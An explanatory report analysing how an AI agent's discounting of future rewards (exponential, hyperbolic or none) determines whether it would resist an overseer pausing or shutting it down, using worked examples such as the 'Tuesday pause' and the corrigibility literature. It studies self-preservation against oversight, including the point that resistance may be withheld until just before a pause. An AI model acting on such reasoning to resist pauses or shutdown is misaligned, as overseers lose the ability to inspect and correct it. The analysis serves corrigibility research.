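# How an agent's discounting of future rewards affects whether it resists being paused

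## What a pause is, and how agents weigh later rewards

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person saving for old age or a program playing chess. Theorists usually describe the goal through rewards, numbers that measure how well things go for the agent at each moment. In most of their models, a reward counts for less the later it comes, which economists call discounting. An overseer may need to pause an AI system, stopping it for an hour or a day to inspect it or free up a machine, and then letting it carry on. The pause delays the system's later rewards. If the system's choices are sensitive to that delay, it has a reason to avoid the pause, and the strength of that reason depends on how it discounts.

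### Two literatures

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the year before, made an early case that machines would resist being turned off. His example was a robot whose goal is to play chess. It can't play chess while it is off, so it would give a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off, and would act to prevent that. The argument assumes only that the robot has a goal and enough foresight to see that being off would interfere with it, so the robot doesn't need to fear death.

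*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) presents a small model of this. The agent acts once, its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One possible first action makes a press less likely but does some damage to the agent's ordinary work. The paper's first theorem shows that the agent prefers this action whenever its payoff for shutting down is below a certain threshold. In an example not taken from the paper, suppose the work is worth 100, and the action reduces that by 5 and cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. The agent then takes the action unless shutting down is worth at least 88.75 to it. Setting the payoff very high doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then has a reason to get its own button pressed.

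Paul Samuelson wrote down the standard discounting formula in 1937, more or less in passing. Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from income, and turned to choices over time because they would reveal it. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, then asked whether a person who makes the best plan today will still follow it later, when free to reconsider. He concluded that in general the person will not, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between.

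Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) applied Strotz's problem to AI in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. Rationality does not require Samuelson's formula, and Samuelson himself called his assumptions arbitrary, but Miller and Yampolskiy warned that theorists of advanced AI tend to use the formula as if it were required.

### Pauses and shutdowns

A pause here means a stop after which the same agent resumes with the same goals, and a shutdown means a stop after which it never resumes. An agent resists either one when it gives up some reward or puts in effort to prevent, shorten or delay it.

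The words "same goals" matter because if the overseers rewrite the agent's goals during the stop, the resumed agent will work towards something else. The original agent therefore has a reason to object even if the stop takes no time. Soares and colleagues also discuss this incentive, but it does not depend on discounting.

Writers do not always distinguish a pause from a shutdown. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, describes a button that makes an AI suspend itself safely to disk, and somebody could presumably restart it. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, treats shutdown as final. He writes an agent's history as a list of how much it achieves at each step, with shutdown as the last entry.

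His example of an agent whose job is to discover facts makes the difference easy to see. Say that without any interruption it would discover 6 facts, then 2, then 4, then 3. A shutdown at the third step leaves it with 6 and 2. A one-step pause at the same point could go in either of two ways (own illustration):

- The agent picks up where it left off, and the list becomes 6, 2, 0, 4, 3. This is a delaying pause: it moves later rewards further off but destroys none of them.
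- The archive that held the four facts closes while the agent is stopped, and the list becomes 6, 2, 0, 3. This is a forfeiting pause: it destroys rewards, here because a deadline passes.

Plenty of real interruptions would do some of each.

### Value and the discount function

To compare such lists an agent needs a single number for each. The usual recipe multiplies every reward by a weight that depends on how far away it is, and adds up the results:

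V = D(0)·r₀ + D(1)·r₁ + D(2)·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step from now, and so on. V is the value of the whole sequence, and the discount function D gives the weight the agent attaches now to a reward t steps away. Where the future is uncertain, the agent uses expected rewards. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes several shapes that D can take, three of which matter most for pauses.

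Exponential discounting uses D(t) = γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so with γ = 0.9 the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73. Lattimore and Hutter mention that an agent would weigh rewards this way if it had a 10% chance of dying at each step and no interest in what happens afterwards. Miller and Yampolskiy derive the discount factor from an interest rate. For an agent that can borrow and lend at rate i, it is 1/(1+i), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11% per step.

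Hyperbolic discounting uses D(t) = 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, the weights at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. The first step of delay halves a reward's weight, but going from ten steps to eleven reduces it by only a twelfth. Economists often use this function to model people, who tend to mind a day's wait much more when it starts today than when it starts next month.

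An undiscounted agent uses D(t) = 1 at every date: 1, 1, 1, 1.

The table compares the shapes over longer delays (own illustration). The second exponential column uses a discount factor of 0.5 so it matches the hyperbolic column on the first step.

| Steps of delay | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
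| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.04 | under 0.00001 | 0.03 | 1 |

If an agent might run forever, its total reward can be infinite. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total to the exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, but the undiscounted sum is infinite. The hyperbolic sum is also infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. An undiscounted agent therefore has to compare options by total reward over a limited stretch or by average reward per step. For the hyperbolic case, Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and keeps the discount curve roughly the same shape.

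An agent is more patient the less its valuation of a reward falls with delay. For an exponential discounter, patience is how close the discount factor γ is to 1. Thornley calls an agent perfectly patient if it is indifferent between any two orderings of the same achievements, so it values the sequence 1, 0, 3, 4 as much as 0, 3, 4, 1.

### The incentive to resist

An agent's incentive to resist a pause is the value of its future without the pause minus the value of its future with it. The agent resists when this difference exceeds the value it would lose by resisting.

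If the fact-finding agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and looks ahead from the first step, its undisturbed rewards of 6, 2, 4 and 3 have a total discounted value of 13.23 (own illustration). The delaying pause lowers that to 12.68, so the agent would sacrifice up to about 0.54 in discounted reward to avoid it. The forfeiting pause would reduce the 13.23 by 3.24, and the shutdown would reduce it by 5.43.

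Resisting a pause can have several disadvantages for an agent. Thornley points out that tampering with the button takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. He also considers training an agent to dislike tampering itself, which would add another disadvantage. Resistance can also damage the agent's work, as it does in the model of Soares and colleagues.

In that model, the designers have to choose the payoff that follows a shutdown, but if a pause only delays the agent's work, the discount function determines how much the agent values the late work. In the earlier example, the agent interfered unless the outcome after a button press was worth at least 88.75. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values work worth 100 at 90 if it arrives one step late and at 81 if two steps late. With the same threshold, it would leave the button alone for a one-step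 pause but interfere with a two-step pause (own illustration).

### Which clock counts

All of this assumes that a pause adds steps of delay. Whether it does depends on the discount clock, which determines what counts as a step. A pause adds delay if the clock measures calendar time, which continues during the pause, but not if it counts only the agent's own steps.

Engineers face the same choice whenever decisions come at irregular intervals. *Piecewise Affine Dynamical Models of Timed Petri Nets* (2020), a study of emergency call centres, uses a standard framework in which a time t passes between decisions. It gives e^(−αt) as a common discount, which depends on calendar time, with α setting the steepness. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes both options for a program that controls lifts. The program can discount for every clock tick between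 two decisions, or once per decision regardless of the number of ticks. If ten ticks pass and the factor is 0.9, the next decision carries a weight of 0.35 under the first option and 0.9 under the second (own illustration). The theory offers little guidance on which option is right.

If discounting counts only the agent's own steps, and the world doesn't change during a delaying pause, the pause leaves the value of the agent's future rewards unchanged under any discount function. A reward that was five steps away before the pause is still five steps away after it, so the agent has no reason to resist.

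The condition that the world stands still holds in some environments but not in others. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, meets it on a small scale, because the environment waits while the agent selects an action (*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), the same is true for language-model agents in coding and in most computer use, where little changes while the model reasons. In the formal setting of *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), by contrast, the world advances one frame at fixed intervals whatever the agent is doing, and rewards are discounted per frame.

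An agent can lose rewards if the world keeps changing while it is inactive. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compares a slower reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, with a fast decision model called Jev on six types of game. When the game froze during each model's thinking time, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the game kept running, its mean score was 1.51, against 13.51 for Jev. Thinking time differs from a pause imposed by an overseer, but the agent does not act during either, and the comparison shows that results can depend heavily on whether the world stops too. An agent that counts only its own steps when discounting may therefore still have a strong reason to resist a pause that would make it lose rewards.

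The discount clock sets the unit in which an agent measures a reward's distance from the present. It applies only to weights that depend on that distance, which Strotz distinguished from weights that depend on the calendar date. For example, a person may look forward to champagne on 26 September because the date is near or because it is a birthday. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an extreme case in which the choice of unit matters. If one of two copies of an AI travelled at close to the speed of light, the copies would have lived through different amounts of time when they met again, and might disagree about trade-offs. A pause creates a milder mismatch between the time the agent counts and the time everyone else counts.

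From here on, delay means calendar time unless the text states otherwise.

### Plans that change

An agent is time-consistent if it never wants to change an earlier plan merely because time has passed. Many people are not. Lattimore and Hutter note that people commonly prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they often prefer the $100. Hyperbolic discounters can switch like this, but exponential discounters do not.

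A time-inconsistent agent is naive if it wrongly expects its later selves to follow its present plan, and sophisticated if it correctly predicts what they will do. A sophisticated agent may therefore look for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts its later choices.

### The Tuesday pause

We can use one example for every kind of agent. On Monday, an agent is working on a task that it would finish on Tuesday for a reward of 30. Its overseer plans to pause it for one day on Tuesday. If the agent accepts the pause, it finishes on Wednesday and still earns 30. If it resists, it finishes on Tuesday, but the effort of resisting damages its work and it earns only 16.

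Miller and Yampolskiy give their agent a choice between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. Treating that choice as a pause is this report's own illustration. In this illustration, the pause is a delaying one, and an agent that resists it forgoes 14, the difference between good work on Wednesday and spoiled work on Tuesday.

The agent can compare its options on Monday or on Tuesday, when the pause is about to begin. On Monday, the spoiled work is one day away and the good work is two days away. On Tuesday, the spoiled work is available immediately and the good work is one day away. The rewards and the one-day gap between them are the same on both days, but on Tuesday the agent is one day closer to each reward.

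## Exponential discounters facing one pause

In the Tuesday example, the spoiled work is worth 16γ to an exponential discounter on Monday, and the good work is worth 30γ². The agent accepts the pause if 30γ² is at least 16γ. Dividing both sides by γ gives 30γ ≥ 16, so it accepts if γ is at least 16/30, or about 0.53. (The calculations from here on are own illustrations unless the text names a source for them.)

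By Tuesday the spoiled work is worth 16 and the good work 30γ, which leads to the same condition.

| Discount factor | Monday: resist / accept | Tuesday: resist / accept | Choice on both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 / 7.5 | 16 / 15 | Resist |
| 0.6 | 9.6 / 10.8 | 16 / 18 | Accept |
| 0.9 | 14.4 / 24.3 | 16 / 27 | Accept |

Miller and Yampolskiy show that an exponential discounter's ranking of any two rewards stays the same as the rewards get closer. If X is one period away and Y is two periods away, the agent prefers X when γX > γ²Y. A period later, both values have grown by a factor of 1/γ, so the agent prefers X when X > γY, which is the same condition.

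Exponential discounting is the only kind that depends only on delay and guarantees that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment. Strotz showed this for continuous time, and Lattimore and Hutter prove it for agents that act in steps. The guarantee holds only if the agent will weight future dates tomorrow in the same proportions as it does today. If the weights depend only on delay, each must then be the same multiple of the one before, which is the definition of exponential discounting.

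In one example from their paper, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on while the agent waits. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 decides at the start to wait two steps and take the 3/4, and it does. An agent that gives full weight to the current and next steps and none to later ones always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects.

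The amount of notice an overseer gives therefore doesn't affect whether an exponential discounter accepts a pause. An agent that would accept Tuesday's pause when told on Monday would also accept it when told on Tuesday, as long as its options are the same.

### Delaying a single reward

Suppose the agent expects one reward R in T steps, and a delaying pause of d steps comes first. Without the pause the reward is worth γ^T·R. With it, the reward arrives after T + d steps and is worth γ^(T+d)·R. The agent's loss is the difference:

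Loss = γ^T · (1 − γ^d) · R

The pause removes a fraction 1 − γ^d of the reward's original value. This fraction doesn't depend on T, so a ten-step pause removes the same share whether the reward is due next week or next year. With γ = 0.9, a one-step pause removes 10% of the reward's value, a ten-step pause 65% and a thirty-step pause 96%.

If the agent discounts because it might die at any step, that fraction, 1 − γ^d, is also the probability that it dies during the pause. But if it can't die while it is switched off, this reason for discounting doesn't apply to the pause, and the delay doesn't reduce its expected reward.

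In the Tuesday example, resisting spoils 14/30 of the reward, or about 47%. The agent compares that with the share it would lose by waiting a day, which is 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9 it would lose only 10% by waiting, so it does better not to resist.

A similar trade-off arises in training language models. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a reward for a correct final answer, discounted for every token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning before it. This is one reward due in T steps, where T is the length of the reasoning. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies that achieve it, the shortest successful reasoning. If γ is too low, a shorter but less successful policy can be the best one. The Tuesday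 choice has the same form as choosing between a quick answer with a 16-in-30 chance of being right and an answer one step later that is certain to be right.

In the experiments, models trained with discounting produced considerably shorter reasoning and were as accurate as models trained without it. It's less clear that such training would make a model resist a pause. The discount counts only reasoning tokens, and a paused model produces none, so a pause doesn't reduce the discounted reward.

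### The loss is largest at middling patience

Greater patience has two opposing effects on the loss from a delaying pause, so the loss does not rise or fall steadily with γ. A more patient agent cares more about the future, so the factor γ^T, which is the weight it gives the reward without the pause, rises with γ. It also minds waiting less, so the factor 1 − γ^d, which is the share of that value the delay removes, falls with γ.

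The table shows the result for a reward ten steps away and a ten-step pause.

| Discount factor | Weight on the reward without a pause | Share of that lost to the pause | Loss as a share of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 89% | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 65% | 22.7% |
| 0.933 | 0.500 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A ten-step delay removes nearly all of the reward's value for the agent with γ = 0.5, but the reward was already worth almost nothing to it. The agent with γ = 0.999 values the reward almost in full with or without the delay. The loss is zero when γ = 0 or γ = 1.

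To find the peak, differentiate γ^T − γ^(T+d) with respect to γ and set the result to zero. This gives Tγ^(T−1) = (T+d)γ^(T+d−1), which simplifies to

γ^d = T/(T+d)

When the reward is ten steps away and the pause lasts ten steps (T = d = 10), the loss peaks at γ ≈ 0.933, where γ^10 is one half and the agent loses a quarter of R. The peak depends on how far off the reward is. If the reward is one step away, the loss from a ten-step pause peaks at γ ≈ 0.79, where it is 72% of R. If the reward is a hundred steps away, the loss peaks at γ ≈ 0.991, where it is 3.5% of R. If the reward is due immediately, the loss is (1 − γ^d)R, so there is no intermediate peak and the least patient agent loses most.

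Now suppose R is 100 and the agent can prevent the pause by giving up 20 immediately. It does so if it would lose more than 20 from the pause, which is true for discount factors between about 0.88 and 0.97. Agents with lower or higher discount factors accept the pause. If a designer made an agent more patient by raising its discount factor from 0.8 to 0.9, the agent would go from accepting the pause to resisting it. Raising the discount factor further, to 0.99, would make the agent accept the pause again.

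The same pattern occurs in decisions that don't involve pauses. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example in which an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or choose a path that gives a reward of 6 after one step and −8 after two. The path is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. They also prove that the better of two options can switch back and forth arbitrarily many times as γ rises. So in general, you can't predict which of two agents will choose a given option just from knowing which is more patient.

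In *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment*, Chetty (2004) finds a similar hump in a model of firms that can invest now or wait to learn whether a project is likely to succeed. A firm invests now only if it expects a profit and if waiting would raise that expected profit by less than the interest rate. When rates are very low, many firms wait. A small rise makes waiting more expensive, so more of them invest at once. When rates are high, a further rise makes projects unprofitable, and investment falls. The firms gain information by waiting, whereas the paused agent gains nothing, but in both cases heavier discounting increases the loss from delay and makes the eventual payoff worth less.

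An agent that could spend the 20 at any point before the pause would rather do it late. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a ten-step pause starts ten steps before the reward is due. Twenty steps before the due date, avoiding the pause is worth only 7.9 to the agent, so it won't spend 20 on it. Ten steps later, avoiding the pause is worth 22.7, so the agent spends the 20. The agent planned this from the start, so it hasn't changed its mind. An overseer who sees no resistance well before a pause shouldn't conclude that the agent will accept it.

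### A steady stream of rewards

Many agents would earn rewards continuously instead of waiting for a single one. Suppose an agent earns r at every step, without end. The value of its future is r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1−γ). If a pause of d steps starts now, the agent misses the first d terms, so its loss is

r + γr + … + γ^(d−1)r = r(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

For a ten-step pause this gives:

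| Discount factor | Value of the future without a pause | Loss from the pause | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2r | 2.0r | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10r | 6.5r | 65% |
| 0.99 | 100r | 9.6r | 9.6% |
| 0.999 | 1,000r | 9.96r | 1.0% |

A more patient agent loses more value from the pause, but that loss is a smaller share of the total value it places on the future. The loss can't exceed 10r, because the agent misses ten rewards and gives none of them a weight above 1. The total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the share lost approaches zero.

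Whether an agent resists depends on the absolute size of its loss, rather than the share of its total value that it loses. Suppose an agent must give up 8r immediately to resist. The agent with γ = 0.9 accepts the pause because it would lose only 6.5r, although this is 65% of its total value. The agent with γ = 0.99 would lose less than a tenth of its total value, but it resists because that loss is more than 8r.

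*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on learning algorithms, helps explain why the total is a poor guide. It splits the value of being in any situation into two parts. The first is the agent's average reward divided by 1 − γ. This part makes up most of the total when γ is high, but it is the same in every situation, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. The second part, which is usually much smaller, varies between situations and determines what the agent does.

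Their example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which moving from A to B pays 3 and the other two moves pay nothing. Increasing γ from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the value of being in A from 6.15 to 101.01, but the difference in value between A and B falls only from 2.22 to 2.02.

The same is true of a one-step pause in this loop. At γ = 0.8, the agent loses 1.23 in discounted reward if the pause comes in A, just before the payment, and 0.79 if it comes in B, just after. At γ = 0.99, the losses are 1.01 and 0.99. The more patient agent loses roughly one step's average reward whenever the pause comes, so the timing matters much less to it than to the less patient agent.

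The share of value lost is still useful when resisting also reduces the agent's total value by some share. If resisting reduced every later reward by 2%, an agent with γ = 0.999 would accept the ten-step pause, because it would lose 2% of its value by resisting and only about 1% by being paused. Comparing amounts gives the same answer, since resisting loses 20r and the pause loses 9.96r. The Tuesday example also works this way, since resisting spoils a share of the only reward.

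*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses both measures in a model of permanent shutdown. The incentive to resist is a difference in value after subtracting a one-off penalty, but it counts as significant only if it is at least 5% of the value of not resisting. Saklakov describes the 5% as somewhat arbitrary and intends it as a margin for errors in estimating the agent's payoffs. For pauses, such a margin could exclude a real incentive. If the agent with γ = 0.999 could avoid the ten-step pause by giving up 5r, it would resist because it would gain 4.96r, even though that is only about 0.5% of the value of accepting the pause.

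When the stream of rewards is endless, pauses that delay rewards are hard to tell apart from pauses that forfeit them. We can describe a ten-step pause as moving every reward back by ten steps, or as destroying ten rewards and leaving the rest alone. The agent ends up with the same sequence either way.

Whether a pause delays rewards or destroys them matters once the work has an end. Suppose the agent has a queue of 50 tasks, does one per step, and earns r for each. A ten-step pause at the start delays the whole queue, but the agent still finishes it. The loss in discounted value is 6.5r at γ = 0.9, rises to about 7.4r at γ = 0.95, and then drops to 3.8r at γ = 0.99 and 0.5r at γ = 0.999. If the work instead stops on a fixed date, 50 steps from now, the pause destroys ten rewards, and the loss climbs towards 10r as the agent becomes more patient. A very patient agent would therefore give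 up almost the full value of ten tasks to avoid a pause when the end date is fixed, but very little to avoid one that only delays the queue.

### When the agent has to pay first

In a reversed version of the Tuesday example, the cost of resisting comes before the benefit. Suppose a forfeiting pause would destroy a result worth 30 that the agent expects on Wednesday, and the agent can protect that result only by giving up 16 on Tuesday.

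On Tuesday, resisting means giving up 16 to save something worth 30γ, so the agent resists if γ is above 16/30. On Monday it compares 16γ with 30γ² and reaches the same decision. With γ = 0.9, it gives up 16 to save 27. With γ = 0.5, it would save only 15, so it lets the pause go ahead. The threshold is the same as in the original example, but now the patient agent is the one that resists.

Whether patience makes an agent more or less likely to resist depends on the order of the gains and losses from resisting, compared with accepting the pause. In the original example, the agent gains 16 on Tuesday by resisting and loses 30 on Wednesday. In the reversed example, it loses 16 on Tuesday and gains 30 on Wednesday. The table adds other cases, including the earlier one in which the agent gives up 20 to avoid a delay to a reward of 100.

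| Type of pause | When resisting costs the agent something | Gains and losses from resisting, in order | Who resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying | When the reward arrives, because the work is spoiled | +16, −30 | Impatient agents |
| Delaying | Before the reward | −20, +100, −100 | Agents of middling patience |
| Forfeiting | Before the reward | −16, +30 | Patient agents |
| Forfeiting | When the reward arrives, because the work is spoiled | +16 | Any agent that gives the reward some weight |
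| Forfeiting | After the reward, for instance as a later penalty | +16, −30 | Impatient agents |

The number of break-even values of γ is at most the number of sign changes in the list, by Descartes' rule of signs for polynomials. One sign change means there is a single threshold. If that threshold lies above 1, every agent makes the same choice. Two sign changes mean there are two thresholds or none. The delaying case with an upfront cost has two thresholds if the cost is 20. It has none if the cost is 30, because no agent in that example loses more than 25 from the pause.

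Financial analysts run into this when they judge a project by its internal rate of return, the interest rate at which it breaks even. A project can have two such rates if money goes out, comes in and then goes out again. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Multiple Internal Rates of Return for a Stadium Project* is a teaching case on this problem. In it, a young engineering economist can see a project's benefits from its net present value, but the problem arises when senior management insists on using the internal rate of return.

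Real pauses often delay a reward and also risk forfeiting it, and even a small risk of forfeiture can matter more to a patient agent than the delay. In the earlier example, a ten-step pause delays a reward that is ten steps away. If the pause also has a 10% chance of making the agent miss a deadline and lose the reward, the expected loss at γ = 0.9 rises from 22.7% of R to 23.9%. At γ = 0.99 it roughly doubles, from 8.6% to 16.8%, and at γ = 0.999 it rises from 1.0% to 10.8%. An overseer would reduce a very patient agent's expected loss more by extending the deadline than by shortening the pause, provided the shorter pause carried the same risk.

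### Comparing the patience of two agents

All these comparisons change γ and keep the rewards the same. *Delay aversion* (Benoît and Ok, 2007) shows that when the rewards can differ too, a lower discount factor doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference for having things early. It compares two people who each have a fixed sum to spend over time. One gets satisfaction in proportion to spending, and the other in proportion to its square root. The first person spends everything immediately, despite having the higher discount factor. The second spreads the money out, because the first few units spent in any period bring a lot of satisfaction.

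The same thing can happen with a pause. Suppose 16 and 30 measure the agent's output on the Tuesday task, and its reward is the square root of its output. The spoiled work is then worth 4 to it and the good work about 5.5, so it accepts the pause only if γ is at least 0.73. With γ = 0.7 this agent resists, while an agent whose reward is proportional to its output accepts even with γ = 0.6.

When each option is a single reward at a single date, an observer can't infer an agent's discount factor from its choices alone. Benoît and Ok point out that any discount factor between 0 and 1 can represent the same preferences if one adjusts the reward scale to match. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 16 and 30 chooses exactly like an agent with γ = 0.81 and rewards of 256 and 900, because squaring the discounted values preserves their ranking. A designer who sets both the rewards and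 γ knows which description is correct, but someone who only sees that an agent accepted Tuesday's pause would also need to know how it values the work to infer its discount factor.

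## Agents that do not discount at all

In the Tuesday example, an undiscounted agent compares 16 with 30 on both Monday and Tuesday, so it accepts the pause each day. It wouldn't give up even one unit of reward to avoid the delay. This fits the intuition that an agent with unlimited patience loses nothing by waiting.

But the example has only one task, which the agent can still do after the pause. If the agent has more work to do, its choice depends on when that work ends. If the work never ends, the choice depends on how the agent compares infinite sequences of rewards.

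### Work that waits

In the earlier example, the agent has a queue of 50 tasks, each worth r and with no deadline. If it does not discount, it earns 50r in total whether it is paused for ten steps, for ten thousand, or not at all, because a pause only adds steps with zero reward.

The agent is indifferent to such a pause, which is weaker than being willing to accept it. If it could prevent the pause without losing any reward, both options would have the same total, and the theory wouldn't determine which it chose. If resisting would lose it any reward, it would accept the pause. But a small risk from the pause can make it resist. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the machine never restarts, the agent expects to lose 0.00005r by accepting the pause, and it will resist if resisting would lose it less than that.

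An agent that is indifferent to delay may never collect its reward. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers a one-off reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 while the agent waits. An undiscounted agent that will run for a known number of steps does best to collect at the last one. If it will run forever, waiting another step always increases the reward, so it never collects.

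### A fixed last day

Lattimore and Hutter describe a fixed-lifetime agent, which gives equal weight to all rewards up to a certain date and none to later rewards. Such an agent is time-consistent, but its designer has to know the lifetime in advance.

If the agent has H steps left and earns a reward of r at each, its total future reward is Hr. A pause of d steps reduces that to (H − d)r, so the agent loses dr, or d/H of the total. With 50 steps left, a ten-step pause removes a fifth of the reward it could still earn.

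This assumes that the agent's operation ends on a fixed date. If it instead has a licence for 50 runs, the pause postpones the end without reducing the agent's total reward.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) draws the same distinction for civilisations, using a scenario in which all human progress comes a year earlier. If humanity's end has a fixed date, for instance because the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality, which may be much higher. If progress causes the end, for instance through the discovery of a weapon, the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year without gaining one.

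A pause delays an agent's work. If the end date is fixed, the agent loses the work it would have done last, which may be worth more than the work it would have done during the pause. Suppose an agent improves with practice and would earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 over a ten-step lifetime. If it is paused for two steps at the very start, it still earns the 1 and the 2 afterwards but runs out of time for the 9 and the 10, so it loses 19 rather than 3. An overseer who judged the agent's loss from its current output would underestimate its incentive to resist.

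### When the total is infinite

If an agent doesn't discount and earns r at every step forever, its total reward is infinite with or without a pause, so subtracting one total from the other can't give the loss from the pause. In some environments, the total doesn't exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) mentions an environment that responds to the agent's actions with rewards of −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, so the running total keeps switching between −1 and 0.

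One solution is to judge by the long-run average, which is the value that the average reward per step over the first m steps approaches as m grows. For the alternating rewards, it is 0. If an agent receives r per step after an initial ten-step pause, its average is 0.9r after 100 steps and 0.999r after 10,000, and it approaches r. That is also the long-run average without the pause, so the agent loses nothing by being paused. The same is true of any single pause that eventually ends. Hutter says that no finite initial stretch affects the long-run average, and calls this both obvious and a problem.

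The problem is that reward lost by resisting doesn't lower the long-run average either. An agent that ruined a million steps of work to prevent a ten-step pause would still average r in the long run. With the 50-task queue, a small loss from resisting was enough to make the agent accept the pause, but here no finite loss is enough. The average gives the agent no reason to either resist a single pause or accept it, so a designer who wanted it to accept would need to add a rule for breaking ties.

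Pauses that take up a fixed share of the agent's time lower its average reward. If the overseer pauses the agent for one step in every ten, the average falls from r to 0.9r. A permanent shutdown takes up all the remaining time and lowers the average to zero.

The long-run average can also fail to exist. Hutter gives two sequences of rewards that can be read as schedules of work and pauses. An agent that works for one step, stops for two, works for three, stops for four and so on has a long-run average of half its normal reward. If each stretch is instead twice as long as the one before (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the average keeps swinging between about a third and two-thirds of the normal reward. The agent then has no long-run average to compare with r, so its loss from the pauses is undefined.

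An agent can also compare endless streams of reward by their running totals. It prefers one option to another if the first option's total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. A ten-step pause leaves the agent's total 10r lower at every later date, so the agent would give up anything less than 10r to avoid it. An exponential discounter's loss from the same pause also approaches 10r as γ approaches 1.

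Running totals don't rank every pair of options. In the environment with alternating rewards, a one-step pause changes the totals from −1, 0, −1, 0 to 0, −1, 0, −1. The pause makes the total higher at one step and lower at the next, so the totals don't determine whether it made the agent better or worse off.

These differences change the answer to the Tuesday example when the agent has other work. Suppose it has one job each day from Tuesday onwards, each with a reward of 30, and resisting the pause lowers the first job's reward to 16 but doesn't affect the others.

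| The agent's work | If it accepts | If it resists | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four jobs, with no deadline | 120 in total | 106 in total | Accept |
| One job a day until Friday, when all work ends | 90 in total | 106 in total | Resist |
| One job a day forever, judged by long-run average | 30 per day | 30 per day | Indifferent |
| One job a day forever, judged by running totals | 30 behind for good | 14 behind for good | Resist |

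None of these agents discounts. Two of them resist because the pause takes a day's work that they can't make up later.

Hutter also describes agents that come closer to not discounting as they age. One such agent weights the reward at step k of its life by 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights depend on the date and not on the delay, so the agent keeps to its plans although it isn't an exponential discounter. If it receives a steady reward r per step, a pause of d steps at age k removes a share d/(k + d) of its remaining value. A ten-step pause removes half of that value at age 10 but only 1% at age 990. Measured in current rewards, though, the loss rises from 5.5r to 9.9r. The agent would therefore give up more current reward to avoid the same pause as it ages, just as an exponential discounter with the same rewards would if its γ were higher.

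### Environments that supply the preference for early rewards

Another way to keep the total reward finite is to restrict the environment. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) sought a measure of intelligence that covered tasks of every length. Exponential discounting limits how far ahead an agent plans, to about 20 steps when γ = 0.95, and some tasks need more than that. Legg and Hutter therefore dropped the discount factor and considered only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. In their view, the rewards from such an environment already include any preference for getting things early.

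For example, an environment could give a reward of 1/2 for work on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. An agent that does not discount loses 1 − (1/2)^d of the total reward if it misses the first d days. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 that misses the same days of a constant reward stream loses the same share of its discounted value. If the reward for good work in the Tuesday example halves with each day of delay, an agent that does not discount gets 16 by resisting and 15 by accepting, so it resists even though it weights every date equally.

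When an agent does not discount, the effect of a pause depends on the clock that sets the environment's rewards, just as it depended on the discount clock for agents that do discount. If the environment gives a reward of 1/2 for the agent's first piece of work whenever the agent does it, the agent loses no reward by being paused. An overseer who knows that an agent does not discount can therefore infer little about whether it will resist a pause without also knowing how its rewards depend on the date.

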